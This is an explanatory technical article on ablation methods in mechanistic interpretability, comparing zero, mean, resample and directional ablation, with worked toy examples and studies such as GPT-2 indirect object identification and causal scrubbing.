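# Zero, mean and resample ablation, and the problem of off-distribution activations

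## What an ablation experiment does and what it is meant to show

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network contributes to its behaviour. The experimenter disables the part, runs the network on a set of inputs and compares the results with the intact network's. Neuroscientists have long studied brains with damage to one region, and when the damage accompanies a lost ability, they infer that the region helped produce that ability. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats ablation as the counterpart of these lesion studies. Ablation is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

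Much of this work uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The sentence contains two names, one of which occurs twice, and the right answer is the other one, here "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, completes such sentences. The paper generated them from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

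### How a transformer arrives at the next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the same kind of network that underlies ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. This vector is the first term in a running sum called the residual stream. Each position has its own running sum, and every later component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in.

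Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at this and every earlier position, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the values, converted back to the size of the residual stream. In the apple sentence, a few heads in the late layers put most of their weight on "John" when they compute the output at the last position, which copies the name there. Wang and colleagues call these name mover heads.

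The other main component, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. GPT-2 small stacks 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the residual stream after layer *L* as

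h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to L,

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and MLP blocks of each layer have added. The additive form is what makes ablation practical. An experimenter can swap one term of the sum and leave the others as they are, at least until the later layers compute theirs from the altered total.

After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

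The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before a component reads it. Barez and colleagues follow common practice in omitting this step, because for a fixed input it does little more than multiply the vector by a constant. But an ablation changes the input to this step. Removing a large term from the sum changes the scaling factor, so every remaining term counts for slightly more or less than before.

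### A concept can be present without being in use

A component's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. One way to study activations that takes little compute is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activation. For instance, a probe might learn to tell from the activation at the last word whether the repeated name was Mary or John. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activation contains that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies the method's main limitation, which is that the probe is separate from the original network and may use a correlation that plays no part in the network's predictions.

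Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one of its internal units always holds the sum of the first two, but the weight on the connection leaving that unit is zero. A probe will read the sum off the unit perfectly, even though the unit never affects anything. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network of this type to prove formally that a probe can find information the network doesn't use.

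A probe would give the same reading for the idle unit as for a working one, so the experimenter has to change the unit's value to tell them apart. Given the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it again on the same inputs, but overwrites the unit with 9, the value it takes when the inputs are 4, 5 and 6. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12 if the network uses the unit as the sum of the first two numbers, and stays at 6 if the connection is dead.

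Early studies of transformers often treated attention weights as a record of which words mattered. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that experiments by Jain and Wallace in 2019 showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions. Researchers kept plotting the weights to generate hypotheses, and began ablating heads to test them.

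In a recent example on the IOI task, a feature correlated strongly with the model's failures, but removing it did not improve accuracy. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active when the model failed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active units, called features, out of a very large set. One feature, whose automatic label was about cryptographic keys, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and on only 3 of the 239 successes. The explanation seemed to be that prompts in which someone hands over "the keys" set off a misplaced concept that derails the model. But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature on the 45 prompts about keys, accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, that is, from three correct answers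 to two.

The feature tracked the failures, but removing it did not fix them. This rules out the simple version of the "keys" explanation, in which this one feature caused the failures. Other versions remain possible, because nine other features tracked the failures almost as closely and the ablation left them all in place.

Probes are still useful for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues argue that a monitor that only has to flag a dangerous state must detect that the information is present, but not whether the network acts on it. Supporting a claim about how a network produces its behaviour requires an intervention.

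### Overwriting an activation

Researchers write the intervention in the notation of causal inference:

M(x | do(a = a′))

Here M is the network, x the input, a the activation under study and a′ the value that the experimenter puts in its place. The "do" means that the experimenter fixes a at a′ regardless of the input and anything else that would normally determine it. Conditioning on a = a′, as in ordinary conditional probability, would instead select the inputs on which the network produces a′ by itself.

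The experiment runs the network twice on x. The first run is normal, and the experimenter records its output. The second run is identical up to the chosen component, where code replaces a with a′, and the network computes everything after that point from the altered state. The experimenter then compares the two outputs and averages the difference over many inputs.

The comparison needs a measure, and the common ones capture different things. Accuracy is how often the network gives the right answer. It is easy to understand but coarse, because an ablation can remove most of the network's preference for "John" over "Mary" without changing which name scores higher. Accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% on IOI, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, and much of that gap may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues checked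 only whether the right name beat the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model's continuation to begin with the right name, so a harmless "her" or "the" counted as a failure.

The logit difference is the score, or logit, of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI. On a prompt where the difference is exactly 3.56, the right name is e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the wrong one. Unlike accuracy, the logit difference changes gradually, so it can show partial damage. But it doesn't change if both names' scores rise or fall by the same amount, so an ablation could stop the model from predicting a name at all without changing the logit difference. Even without ablation, the right name's average probability is only 49%, since other words take up much of the rest.

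KL divergence, the third common choice, compares the whole output distribution before and after:

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / p′(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t, where p is the probability from the intact network and p′ the probability from the altered one. It is zero only if p and p′ agree on every token, so it detects any change in the probabilities. However, a large value does not show whether the ablation hurt the task being studied or only something unrelated, such as the prediction of punctuation.

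### Is the part necessary, and is it sufficient?

An experimenter can knock out the part under study, or knock out everything else. The first asks whether the behaviour needs the part, and the second whether the part can produce the behaviour alone. If m is the measure, Barez and colleagues score the two as follows:

necessity = 1 − (average m with the part knocked out) / (average m of the intact network)

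sufficiency = (average m with everything else knocked out) / (average m of the intact network)

The second test is the usual one for a circuit, a subset of components that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI and tested it by knocking out the other heads. The logit difference changed by 0.46 from its normal 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This agreement between circuit and full network is called faithfulness. The test left all the MLP blocks running, and the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in the sense that the model can do without the other heads. Later work has also found that the faithfulness score depends on the details of the ablation.

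Both tests can also be run in reverse, starting from a spoiled input. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Beth gave the apple to", which have the right grammar but no correct answer. An experimenter can run the network on the spoiled sentence and write in activations saved from the normal one. This is an example of activation patching, the general method of overwriting activations with ones from another run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the four designs side by side.

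| The network runs on | The experimenter overwrites | If the circuit claim is right, the network |
|---|---|---|
| the normal sentence | the circuit | loses the ability |
| the normal sentence | everything outside the circuit | keeps the ability |
| the spoiled sentence | the circuit, with normal activations | regains the ability |
| the spoiled sentence | everything outside the circuit, with normal activations | still fails |

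The second and third designs both appear to test sufficiency, but the second is stricter. In the second, the experimenter overwrites everything outside the circuit, so those components cannot pass on the information the circuit carries. In the third, the experimenter writes normal activations into a spoiled run, and the information they carry can still travel through components outside the circuit, which may help produce the result.

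A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical circuits running in parallel, where either one is enough to produce the answer. Removing one circuit has no effect, because the other still works. Someone who tested each circuit separately would conclude that the network needs neither, even though it fails when both are removed. Real networks do contain redundant components, and later components sometimes make up for part of what an ablation removed, which researchers call self-repair. A null result from ablating a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component was idle.

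A positive result can also mislead, because breaking almost any part of a network badly enough will lower its score. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of knocking out random sets of components of the same size, and checking behaviours that the part should not affect. If removing a supposed name mover head also ruins the model's arithmetic, the drop on IOI is little evidence that the head handles names. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that even a clean ablation result can show whether a network uses a concept but not how.

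### What to write in place of the old activation

All of this assumes a value for a′. A transformer has no setting in which a head is simply absent. The next layer still reads the residual stream, and that sum must contain some vector in place of the head's output, even if the vector is all zeros.

Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value", because later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Suppose a head adds roughly the same large vector on every sentence, and the name it copies appears only as a small variation around that vector. Replacing the head's output with zeros deletes both the name and the offset, so the later layers receive a total unlike any they received in training. Experimenters can instead write in an average activation or one from another sentence, and each of these removes something different. Any of these replacements may still push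 the network off-distribution, into an internal state that it does not reach on normal inputs. If the logit difference then collapses, the network may have lost information that it uses, or the replacement itself may have disrupted it.

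## Choosing the replacement value: zero, the mean, or another input's activation

Write a(x) for the activation that a component produces on input x, and R for the reference distribution, the set of inputs from which the experimenter takes replacement values. The three standard choices for a′ are:

zero ablation: a′ = 0

mean ablation: a′ = E[a(r)], the average over the inputs r in R

resample ablation: a′ = a(r), for one input r drawn at random from R

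Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call all three "total" ablations because a′ doesn't depend on x. Their own method, optimal ablation, is also total, and replaces the activation with the constant that harms the network's output least. Adding Gaussian noise to the activation is a partial ablation, and so is counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from an input that matches x except in the fact under study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "resample ablation" for any patch from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, so it helps to check where a given paper got its replacement.

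To see what each method deletes, split the activation into its average over R and its deviation from that average:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both the mean and δ(x), the input's deviation from it. Mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces δ(x) with another input's deviation, δ(r). Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 on sentences where the right name is Mary and 4 on sentences where it is John, and the two kinds are equally common, so the mean is 5. On a Mary sentence, zero ablation removes the whole 6, including the 5 that is common to both names. Mean ablation removes only the 1 that depends on the name. Resample ablation replaces the 6 with a 6 half the time and a 4 the other half.

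So a large drop under zero ablation may come from losing the 5 rather than the 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes the same split and uses zero ablation. Because of this limit, it treats a large drop only as evidence that the network needs the head when the head is removed completely, not as an estimate of what the head does in normal use.

### The reference distribution sets the question

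Mean and resample ablation keep everything that is constant over R, so the choice of R determines what the experiment tests. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the three-name sentences, which repeat no name, rather than the IOI sentences themselves. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated, and ablating a head that detects the repetition could appear to have no effect. They also averaged each template separately, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another, and a single average would mix the two.

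| Means taken over | What survives the ablation | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| IOI sentences from one template | the grammar, that a name comes next, that one name is a repeat | which names they are |
| three-name sentences from one template | the grammar, that a name comes next | which names they are, and that one is a repeat |
| general web text | only what nearly all text has in common | all of the above |

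Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the network output a name at all. For the narrower question of how the network picks the right name, given that a name comes next, they recommend mean ablation. This advice assumes that the means come from name-filled prompts. A mean over web text would also remove the information that a name comes next, but unlike zero ablation, it would keep the component's general offset. It is therefore often better than zero ablation for studying why the network outputs a name at all.

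In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average over the whole pretraining distribution. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found includes one channel that responds to an opening quote of either kind, which a later attention head uses to locate the quote, and another that distinguishes single quotes from double. Every prompt in the task contains an opening quote, so if the quotes all stood at the same position, a position-by-position mean over those prompts would have roughly preserved the first channel's activation, and the search could have left that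 channel out of the circuit. An average over Python code in general doesn't preserve this activation, so the circuit has to include the channel.

Miller and colleagues also tested a case where the right circuit is known in advance, using a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a short program. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit, but it does under zero ablation, which deletes the positions. An earlier benchmark had scored search algorithms that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation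 circuit instead, and had all three algorithms ablate connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

With resampling, the experimenter chooses the input that supplies the replacement, often called the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of running a network on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and writing in activations from "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the components that handle who the person is, but not those that only signal that the answer is a country, because their output is the same on both prompts. Small changes to the donor can also change what the experiment tests. If the original prompt names John, then Mary, then John again, the answer is Mary. A donor that repeats Mary instead changes both the answer and its place in the sentence. A donor that names Mary, then John, then Mary again changes the answer but leaves it in second place. Heimersheim and Nanda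 suggest narrow changes for exploring a network, and a wide set of prompts that varies every property in the hypothesis for confirming a proposed circuit.

The result also depends on how many inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues computed their means from about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness score kept rising as they averaged over more, probably because an average of seven sentences still contains traces of the particular names in them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value and the reference distribution among the choices that affect the result but are often left unstated.

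### Redwood Research's objections to zero and the mean

Causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. It tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If a component doesn't matter according to the explanation, its replacement activation can come from any input. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) explained why they preferred resampling to using zeros or means.

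"Causal Scrubbing" argues that replacing activations with zeros or means takes the network off-distribution in an unprincipled way. If a component outputs just two numbers, for example, its activations form a cloud of points on a plane. The point (0, 0) may be far from the cloud, and the mean may fall in a hole in the middle of it.

They also argued that the effect on the measured score is unpredictable. Suppose a network estimates some quantity, and one component is irrelevant to the data at hand, but the estimates get larger when that component is set to its average, a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation will then make the network worse if it usually guesses too high on this data, so that the component looks important, and better if it usually guesses too low.

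A small example makes it possible to check both arguments by hand. A network chooses between Mary and John, and LD is Mary's logit minus John's. On Mary sentences the network is right if LD is above zero, and on John sentences it is right if LD is below zero. The number a comes from the component under test, and c comes from the rest of the network:

LD = (a − 5) + c − 4·max(0, 1 − |a − 5|)

Half of the sentences are Mary sentences, with a = 6 and c = 2, and the other half are John sentences, with a = 4 and c = −2. The last term is zero whenever a is at least 1 away from 5, as it always is in normal use. At a = 5 it subtracts 4. This term represents the arbitrary behaviour a network may have in a region that training never reached and so never corrected.

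The intact network gives an LD of 3 on Mary sentences and −3 on John sentences. Without the component's contribution, c alone would give 2 and −2, which still have the correct signs, so an ablation that removed only the information in a should leave accuracy at 100%.

| Replacement for a | LD on Mary sentences (should be above 0) | LD on John sentences (should be below 0) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
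| none (intact) | 3 | −3 | 100% |
| 0 | −3 | −7 | 50% |
| the mean, 5 | −2 | −6 | 50% |
| 6 or 4 at random | 3 or 1 | −1 or −3 | 100% |

Zero ablation fails because the rest of the network still subtracts 5, which pushes every answer towards John. Mean ablation supplies the 5, but the mean falls between the two natural values. From either result, a researcher would conclude that the network needs the component to get half of its answers right. The mean ablation result is a counterexample to the claim in *Beyond Importance* (2026) that mean ablation deals with the distribution shift of zero ablation "by construction". In that paper's test on factual recall in GPT-2 small, however, zero ablation, mean ablation and swapped activations all ranked the same MLP block as most important.

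The effect on the score is also unpredictable. Mean ablation appears to help on John sentences, where it raises John's lead from 3 to 6, but on Mary sentences it turns Mary's lead of 3 into a deficit of 2. Across both kinds of sentence, the right name's lead averages 2 under each of the three ablations. A researcher who reported only the average logit difference would see no disagreement between the methods, even though one leaves accuracy at 100% and the other two cut it to 50%.

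### Averaging activations is not the same as averaging effects

Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network once. Resample ablation runs the network with one natural value at a time, and the experimenter averages the results. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, stress this difference, and add that resampling gives meaningful results only when averaged over many donors. Let f be the function that turns the replaced activation into LD while everything else stays fixed. Mean ablation then measures f(E[a]), and resample ablation measures E[f(a)]. On the Mary sentences above:

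f(E[a]) = f(5) = −2

E[f(a)] = (f(6) + f(4)) / 2 = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

The two are equal if f is a straight line, because the output at the midpoint is then the midpoint of the outputs. They can differ if f bends. In a transformer, the last MLP block adds its output directly to the vector that produces the logits, so the logits are linear in that output, apart from layer normalisation. Everything earlier passes through at least one nonlinear step before reaching the logits, so f may not be straight.

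Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested how much f bends between natural values in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on its false counterpart, or the reverse. At each step, they measured how much individual later units contributed to the verdict. For most of these units, the contribution changed almost linearly. A line fitted to a unit's contributions at the two ends and the midpoint predicted those at the quarter points with a median error of 9% of the unit's range.

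A hole at the midpoint, like the one in the toy example, would have caused a clear departure from the line. The result suggests that values between two natural ones are often harmless, at least for these neurons and this task. It doesn't show that the mean over a large, varied reference distribution is equally safe, because that mean need not lie between the two values in any particular pair.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

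McGrath and colleagues call resampling "probably the most principled" of the methods, because every replacement is an activation that the network really produced. This is also why resampling did well in the toy example: 6 and 4 are both values that a takes in normal use. But resampling breaks the link between a and c. Half the time, a now points to one name while c points to the other, which never happens on a normal sentence. Suppose that LD has one more term:

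−3·max(0, −(a − 5)·c/2)

On normal inputs, a − 5 and c have the same sign, so the term is zero and the network behaves as before. If the signs differ, the term subtracts 3. Resampling now gives an LD of 3 or −2 on Mary sentences, and −3 or −4 on John sentences. Three of the four combinations are right, so accuracy drops to 75%, although the information in a is no more necessary than before. The drop occurs because resampling can pair values of a and c that each occur on normal inputs but never occur together.

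Resampling can now also change the score in misleading ways. On John sentences alone, John's average lead is 3.5, up from 3 in the intact network, so resampling appears to help. Chan and colleagues had expected random replacements to avoid this kind of error.

If an explanation says that four components are unimportant, an experimenter can take all four replacements from one donor input or each from a different one. Chan and colleagues consider both methods reasonable, but the methods test different hypotheses. Separate donors break the correlations between the four components, so if the network still works, the result supports a stronger claim. Chan and colleagues decided against always using a separate donor for every component because they thought the activations should keep some of their usual correlations, though they were "not sure exactly which ones matter".

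### Variation that the network relies on

Chan and colleagues' remaining objection is that a component held at a constant can act only as a fixed offset, which may misrepresent what it normally does. Their example involves dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A network normally computes its answer from two modules, M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses a third module, M3, instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation are the same, and both make the network switch to M3. The score barely changes, so the researcher concludes that M2 is irrelevant, even though the network uses it on every normal input. Under resampling, M2 outputs a plausible but wrong value, so the network doesn't switch to M3 and the score falls.

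Whether this counts against zero ablation depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is whether the network normally uses M2, resampling gives the right answer and zero ablation gives the wrong one. If the question is whether the network could do the task without M2, the small drop under zero ablation gives the right answer. The large drop under resampling comes from M2's wrong value, so it is little evidence of how well the network would do without M2.

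Chan and colleagues call the example "somewhat unrealistic". It requires a network that responds to a zero from M2 as if M2 were missing. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout.

### When the mean is better than resampling

A resampled activation carries information about another input, which can push the network towards a particular wrong answer. Suppose a network has to name which of three equally common sports an athlete plays, and a single component supplies the answer. The intact network gives the right sport a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. If mean ablation works as intended, the network has no information about the athlete's sport and gives each of the three a probability of one third. The loss, a common measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so under mean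 ablation it is ln 3, or 1.10.

Under resampling, the network gives 98% to the sport of whichever athlete the donor prompt was about. One time in three this is the right sport by luck. The other two times the right sport gets 1%. The average loss is

(0.02 + 4.61 + 4.61) / 3 = 3.08

Accuracy is one third under both methods, but resampling produces almost three times the loss of a network that has no information about the athlete. If the experimenter uses only donors with a different sport, accuracy falls to zero. Averaging over more donors makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove this effect, because each run still pushes the output toward its own donor's answer. The mean is better for measuring how much worse the network performs without the component's information, provided that the mean doesn't fall into a gap. It also takes less computation, because it needs only one altered run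 per input, while resampling needs one for each donor.

Resample ablation can push a model towards a wrong answer, and only some metrics detect this. In IOI, replacing a name mover head's activation with one from a three-name sentence may raise the score of "Alice", a name that isn't in the original sentence. The logit difference can miss this, but KL divergence will detect it.

### When zero is a sensible choice

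The usual defence of zero ablation is that if a network was trained with dropout, its later layers have already seen activations set to zero. Chan and colleagues grant only that dropout makes zero "slightly more reasonable", since it is rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that dropout did not make image classifiers robust to losing a larger fraction of units than was dropped in training. Ordinary dropout also removes scattered individual activations, whereas ablating a head removes its whole output at once. Layer dropout, which skips entire layers at random during training, is a closer match, because zeroing a layer then reproduces a state that occurred in training.

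This defence now rarely applies to large language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a recent trend of pretraining large models without dropout, and reports that models scored better without it in its experiments.

Zero is a more natural choice for units that are usually off. Many networks pass their neurons through ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, which it never outputs. Mean ablation therefore switches the neuron slightly on for the 99% of inputs where it was off. Zero ablation doesn't change the neuron's output on those inputs, and on the other 1% it replaces 10 with 0, its most common value. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained to classify small photographs, setting units to zero did significantly less damage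 than setting them to their means.

When a unit's average activation is close to zero, zero and mean ablation replace its activation with nearly the same number. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the two methods gave almost the same results in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, with correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The units in those models have average activations close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. However, a unit that averages zero may never output zero in normal use, for example if it switches between −1 and 1.

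Some recent studies check their zero-ablation results with another method. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with means over corrupted inputs. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring but not conclusive. In the toy example, zero and mean ablation both gave a misleading 50%, for different reasons.

Sparse autoencoder features are the clearest case for zero ablation, because each one is inactive on most inputs. Zeroing a feature at a position where it is already inactive changes nothing there, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that mean ablation shifts the score at the final position wherever the feature is inactive.

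## Removing a single feature instead of a whole component

An attention head often writes several kinds of information into the residual stream, and ablating the head removes all of them. To test whether the network uses one particular concept, the experimenter needs to remove only that concept. Many concepts appear to lie along a direction, given by a unit vector d. The dot product x·d is the coordinate of the activation x along d and measures how strongly the concept is present.

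Directional ablation overwrites that coordinate and leaves the rest of the activation alone. It has two common forms:

plain projection: x′ = x − (x·d)d

mean-centred projection: x′ = x − ((x − μ)·d)d

μ is again the average over the reference distribution. Plain projection sets the coordinate along d to 0, so it is zero ablation confined to one direction. The mean-centred form sets that coordinate to μ·d, which is mean ablation in the same direction.

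### Three values for one coordinate

Suppose d tracks whether a text is in French. The coordinate is 9 on French text and 7 on all other text, and half of the texts in the reference distribution are French, so the average is 8. Projection sets the coordinate to 0 and centring sets it to 8, but a text that isn't French has a coordinate of 7. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose a correction that uses this third value. They remove the coordinate and then add back its average over examples where the concept is absent:

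x′ = x − (x·d)d + (μ_absent·d)d

| New coordinate | Average squared change to the activation | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (49 + 81) / 2 = 65 | What happens if the network loses this coordinate entirely, including the 7 that every text has? |
| 8 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | How much does the network's performance depend on information about whether the text is French? |
| 7 | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 | What would the network do with this text if the concept were absent? |

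After any of these edits, the coordinate is the same on every text, so it gives later components no information about the language. The edits differ only by a constant multiple of d, but the network's later nonlinear steps may respond quite differently to a coordinate of 0 than to one of 8.

Zero is the hardest of the three options to defend because, like zero ablation of a whole head, it also removes the offset that all texts share. Marshall and colleagues argue that plain projection rests on an unjustified assumption that the zero vector means the feature is absent, when typical activations are often far from zero. In their tests, plain projection made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, output nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Plain projection had a milder effect in the transformer Llama 2. So the damage depends on how far zero is from the network's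 usual values.

Setting the coordinate to 7 changes nothing on non-French text, but on French text it falsely indicates that the text isn't French instead of removing the information. Setting it to 8 favours neither answer, but 8 may fall in a gap between the two natural values, like the mean in the earlier toy example.

The choice between 7 and 8 also depends on the reference distribution. If only 1% of the texts are French, the average is 7.02, and centring is nearly the same as setting the coordinate to "absent", but with a balanced set the two differ. A paper that reports mean-centred ablation should therefore state how often the concept occurs in the data used to compute the mean.

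### What removing a direction guarantees

A linear classifier is a probe that takes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. In the best-known mathematical result here, *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a concept if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class. Removing d makes the averages equal when d points from the "absent" average to the "present" average. If d points in another direction, the averages may still differ after the ablation, and a new probe could recover part of the concept.

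The proof puts no condition on the constant, so values of 0, 7 and 8 all hide the concept from linear classifiers, but the constant does determine how much the activation changes. *LEACE* shows that the mean-centred edit, as in the table above, is the smallest by average squared change. Its method still subtracts a multiple of the difference between the class averages, but it calculates the multiple from a weighted reading that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary more.

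*MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case of this method for activations that have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. Activations in real networks seldom meet these conditions. But the smallest edit isn't always the most useful. In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE didn't improve control over the model's behaviour, and in many cases it made control worse.

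Information can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose some other coordinate is always 0 on English text, while on French text it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both languages average 0, but a French text has a higher value than an English text 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about ranking scores, and an MLP block could also exploit the difference because it is nonlinear. A network that still performs well after a directional ablation may therefore be using information that the ablation left behind.

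### Sentiment and truth

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. They tested Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on one-sentence film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%; guessing would give about 50%. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The ablation has to cover every layer because a later component can write the sentiment back into the residual stream.

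Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. When Tigges and colleagues instead replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, accuracy fell by 19 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be storing a summary of the preceding words there. The similar drops suggest that most of what the commas contribute to this task lies along that direction, although the two ablations could have caused errors on different reviews.

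Centring a sentiment feature has a clear meaning because neutral words lie between positive and negative ones, so the average over a balanced set of reviews should be roughly neutral. Truth has no such neutral value. If the coordinate is 9 for true statements and 7 for false ones, the absence of truth is falsehood, at 7, and the average, 8, corresponds to neither true nor false.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, avoided the question by shifting the activation instead of ablating it. They subtracted the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones, and added the difference to the activations of false statements. In the example, this moves 7 to 9 and preserves whatever else varies between statements. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means the shift had no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as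 it labels true ones. They computed the difference from statements about cities and tested the shift on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the shift scored 0.85, and the reverse shift on true statements scored 0.97.

A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the vocabulary statements about as accurately. So a direction can be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it. A strong effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark derived another direction by comparing likely with unlikely final words in text that had nothing to do with facts, and it scored 0.70 and 0.54. They suspect this is because true vocabulary statements are also more probable.

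A shift shows that the coordinate can change the verdict, but not what the model does without any information about truth. The shift is also the same whatever the starting coordinate, so adding the vector to a true statement would push its coordinate to 11, which is steering.

In its study of truth, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adds a candidate direction to false statements to turn the model's "No" into "Yes", and projects the direction out of true statements to turn "Yes" into "No". A model with no information about truth would have no reason to prefer "No", so a consistent flip in the second test suggests that the model treats a low coordinate along the direction as a sign that the statement is false.

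### Ablating a sparse autoencoder feature

All of these experiments start from a concept that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder instead finds thousands of directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by that feature's own direction v_i and adds up the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the whole decomposition as

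x = Σ f_i(x)·v_i + b + ε(x)

The vector b is the same for every input. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture. Training makes this error small while keeping few features active.

To ablate feature k, the experimenter subtracts its term:

x′ = x − f_k(x)·v_k

Zeroing a feature differs from projecting out v_k. In the French example, suppose the autoencoder has a French feature that is 2 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and b supplies the constant 7. On French text, zeroing the feature takes the coordinate from 9 to 7, its value when the concept is absent, whereas projection would take it to 0. Zero is therefore a natural value for the feature but not for the coordinate.

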